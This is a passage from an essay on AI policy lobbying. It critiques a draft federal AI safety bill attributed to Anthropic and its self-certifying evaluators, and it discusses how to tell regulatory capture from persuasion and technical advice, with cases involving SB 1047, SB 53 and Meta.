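Critics compared Anthropic's bill with the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan had introduced in July. Hashim (2026) points out in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that evaluators under Anthropic's bill would need no licence and could certify themselves. Bullock predicted that the evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The court would have to consider how blocking a model would harm its developer, its users and the public, but Nathan Calvin noted that the bill didn't tell it to consider the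 harm from leaving the model available.

The word "imminent" could matter a lot. Suppose a model has a 1 percent chance of enabling a cyberattack that costs $300 billion, and a two-month delay to fix the problem would cost $500 million. The expected damage is $3 billion, so the delay is well worth it. But a judge might reasonably refuse to call a 1 percent chance imminent.

Hashim gives the bill some credit for its provisions on company security, escaped models and automated AI research, which improve on the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic also had good reason to want a judge involved. The government had just taken two of the company's models off the market without explaining the danger, and a court hearing would have forced officials to show their evidence.

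Anthropic first defended the bill as "sensible policies", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). A few days later its head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, promised to revise the wording on state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that the power to halt a model needed protection against abuse, but not so much that nobody could use it. He added that the risk thresholds came from California law and that it was probably time to reconsider them.

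Mowshowitz answered that the government should be able to take a dangerous model down first and argue about it later, because some mistakes with advanced AI can't be undone. He also warned that an evaluator chosen by the developer would probably be the government's only source of information inside the company. The evidence for an urgent court order would then depend on that evaluator.

It is unclear how much power the bill would have taken away. Stanciuc says it barred any other agency or official from suspending a model, while Cimino said it left export controls and other national security powers alone. If Cimino is right, the government could still do to another model what it did to Fable, but if he is wrong, the bill would have removed the only power known to have taken a leading American model off the market.

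In December Amodei admitted that the preemption clause was too broad and that the text should not have looked like a finished bill. He denied that Anthropic had given up on strict regulation, and said it would support mandatory audits, a waiting period to slow AI systems that improve themselves, and federal rules that mainly set a minimum for the states. 凤凰网科技's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车”？* (2026) carries his post in Chinese. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), he also said that some congressional offices had asked for the text, that his team had gone beyond its task, and that he hadn't read it. This answer is more candid than October's, but it is odd that he hadn't read his own company's proposal for a law, since he writes long essays about AI policy.

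### Capture, persuasion and advice

Critics often describe this kind of influence as capture, meaning that officials bend policy to a company's interest at the public's expense. But a company can also persuade officials with arguments that would be just as good coming from someone with nothing to gain. Or it can give technical advice, supplying facts or wording that officials asked for and leaving the decision to them. A company can do all three in one letter, and officials may not be able to tell which parts are which.

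Regulatory capture is an unlikely explanation when a company asks for a rule that would hurt its own business. Anthropic's push for tighter export controls is a less clear case, because the controls would also hold back its Chinese competitors. Its support for SB 53 is ambiguous for the same reason.

It also matters whether officials checked what they heard with people who had different interests. The changes to SB 1047 look more like persuasion than capture, because Anthropic argued for them in a public letter that the bill's supporters could answer. Anthropic's own bill began as technical advice, if congressional offices did ask for it, but the text was confidential, so the staff who received it couldn't easily ask critics about its flaws.

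The most suspicious case in 2026 may be Meta's. Issue One, which campaigns against the influence of money in politics, says that Meta worked behind the scenes to add legal immunity to the Kids Online Safety Act. The change would have shielded the industry from claims about child safety and privacy, including thousands of existing lawsuits. Even if this account is accurate, Meta's attempt would count as capture only if officials went along with it.

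Documents would help to settle such cases. Comparing successive drafts of a bill with companies' letters would show whose wording survived. Records of meetings would show whom officials heard before they changed their minds, and later job moves might show whether anyone was rewarded. The strongest evidence of capture would be officials adopting a company's proposal after their own experts had advised against it. Secrecy makes this hard to check for the administration's testing framework, one of the most important American policies on AI.

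Officials can sometimes learn from companies' disagreements. When OpenAI says a state law is unworkable and Anthropic says it can comply, a legislator without technical staff has good reason to doubt OpenAI. But companies have little reason to correct each other's claims about rules that would cost them all money, such as broader liability for the harm their models cause.
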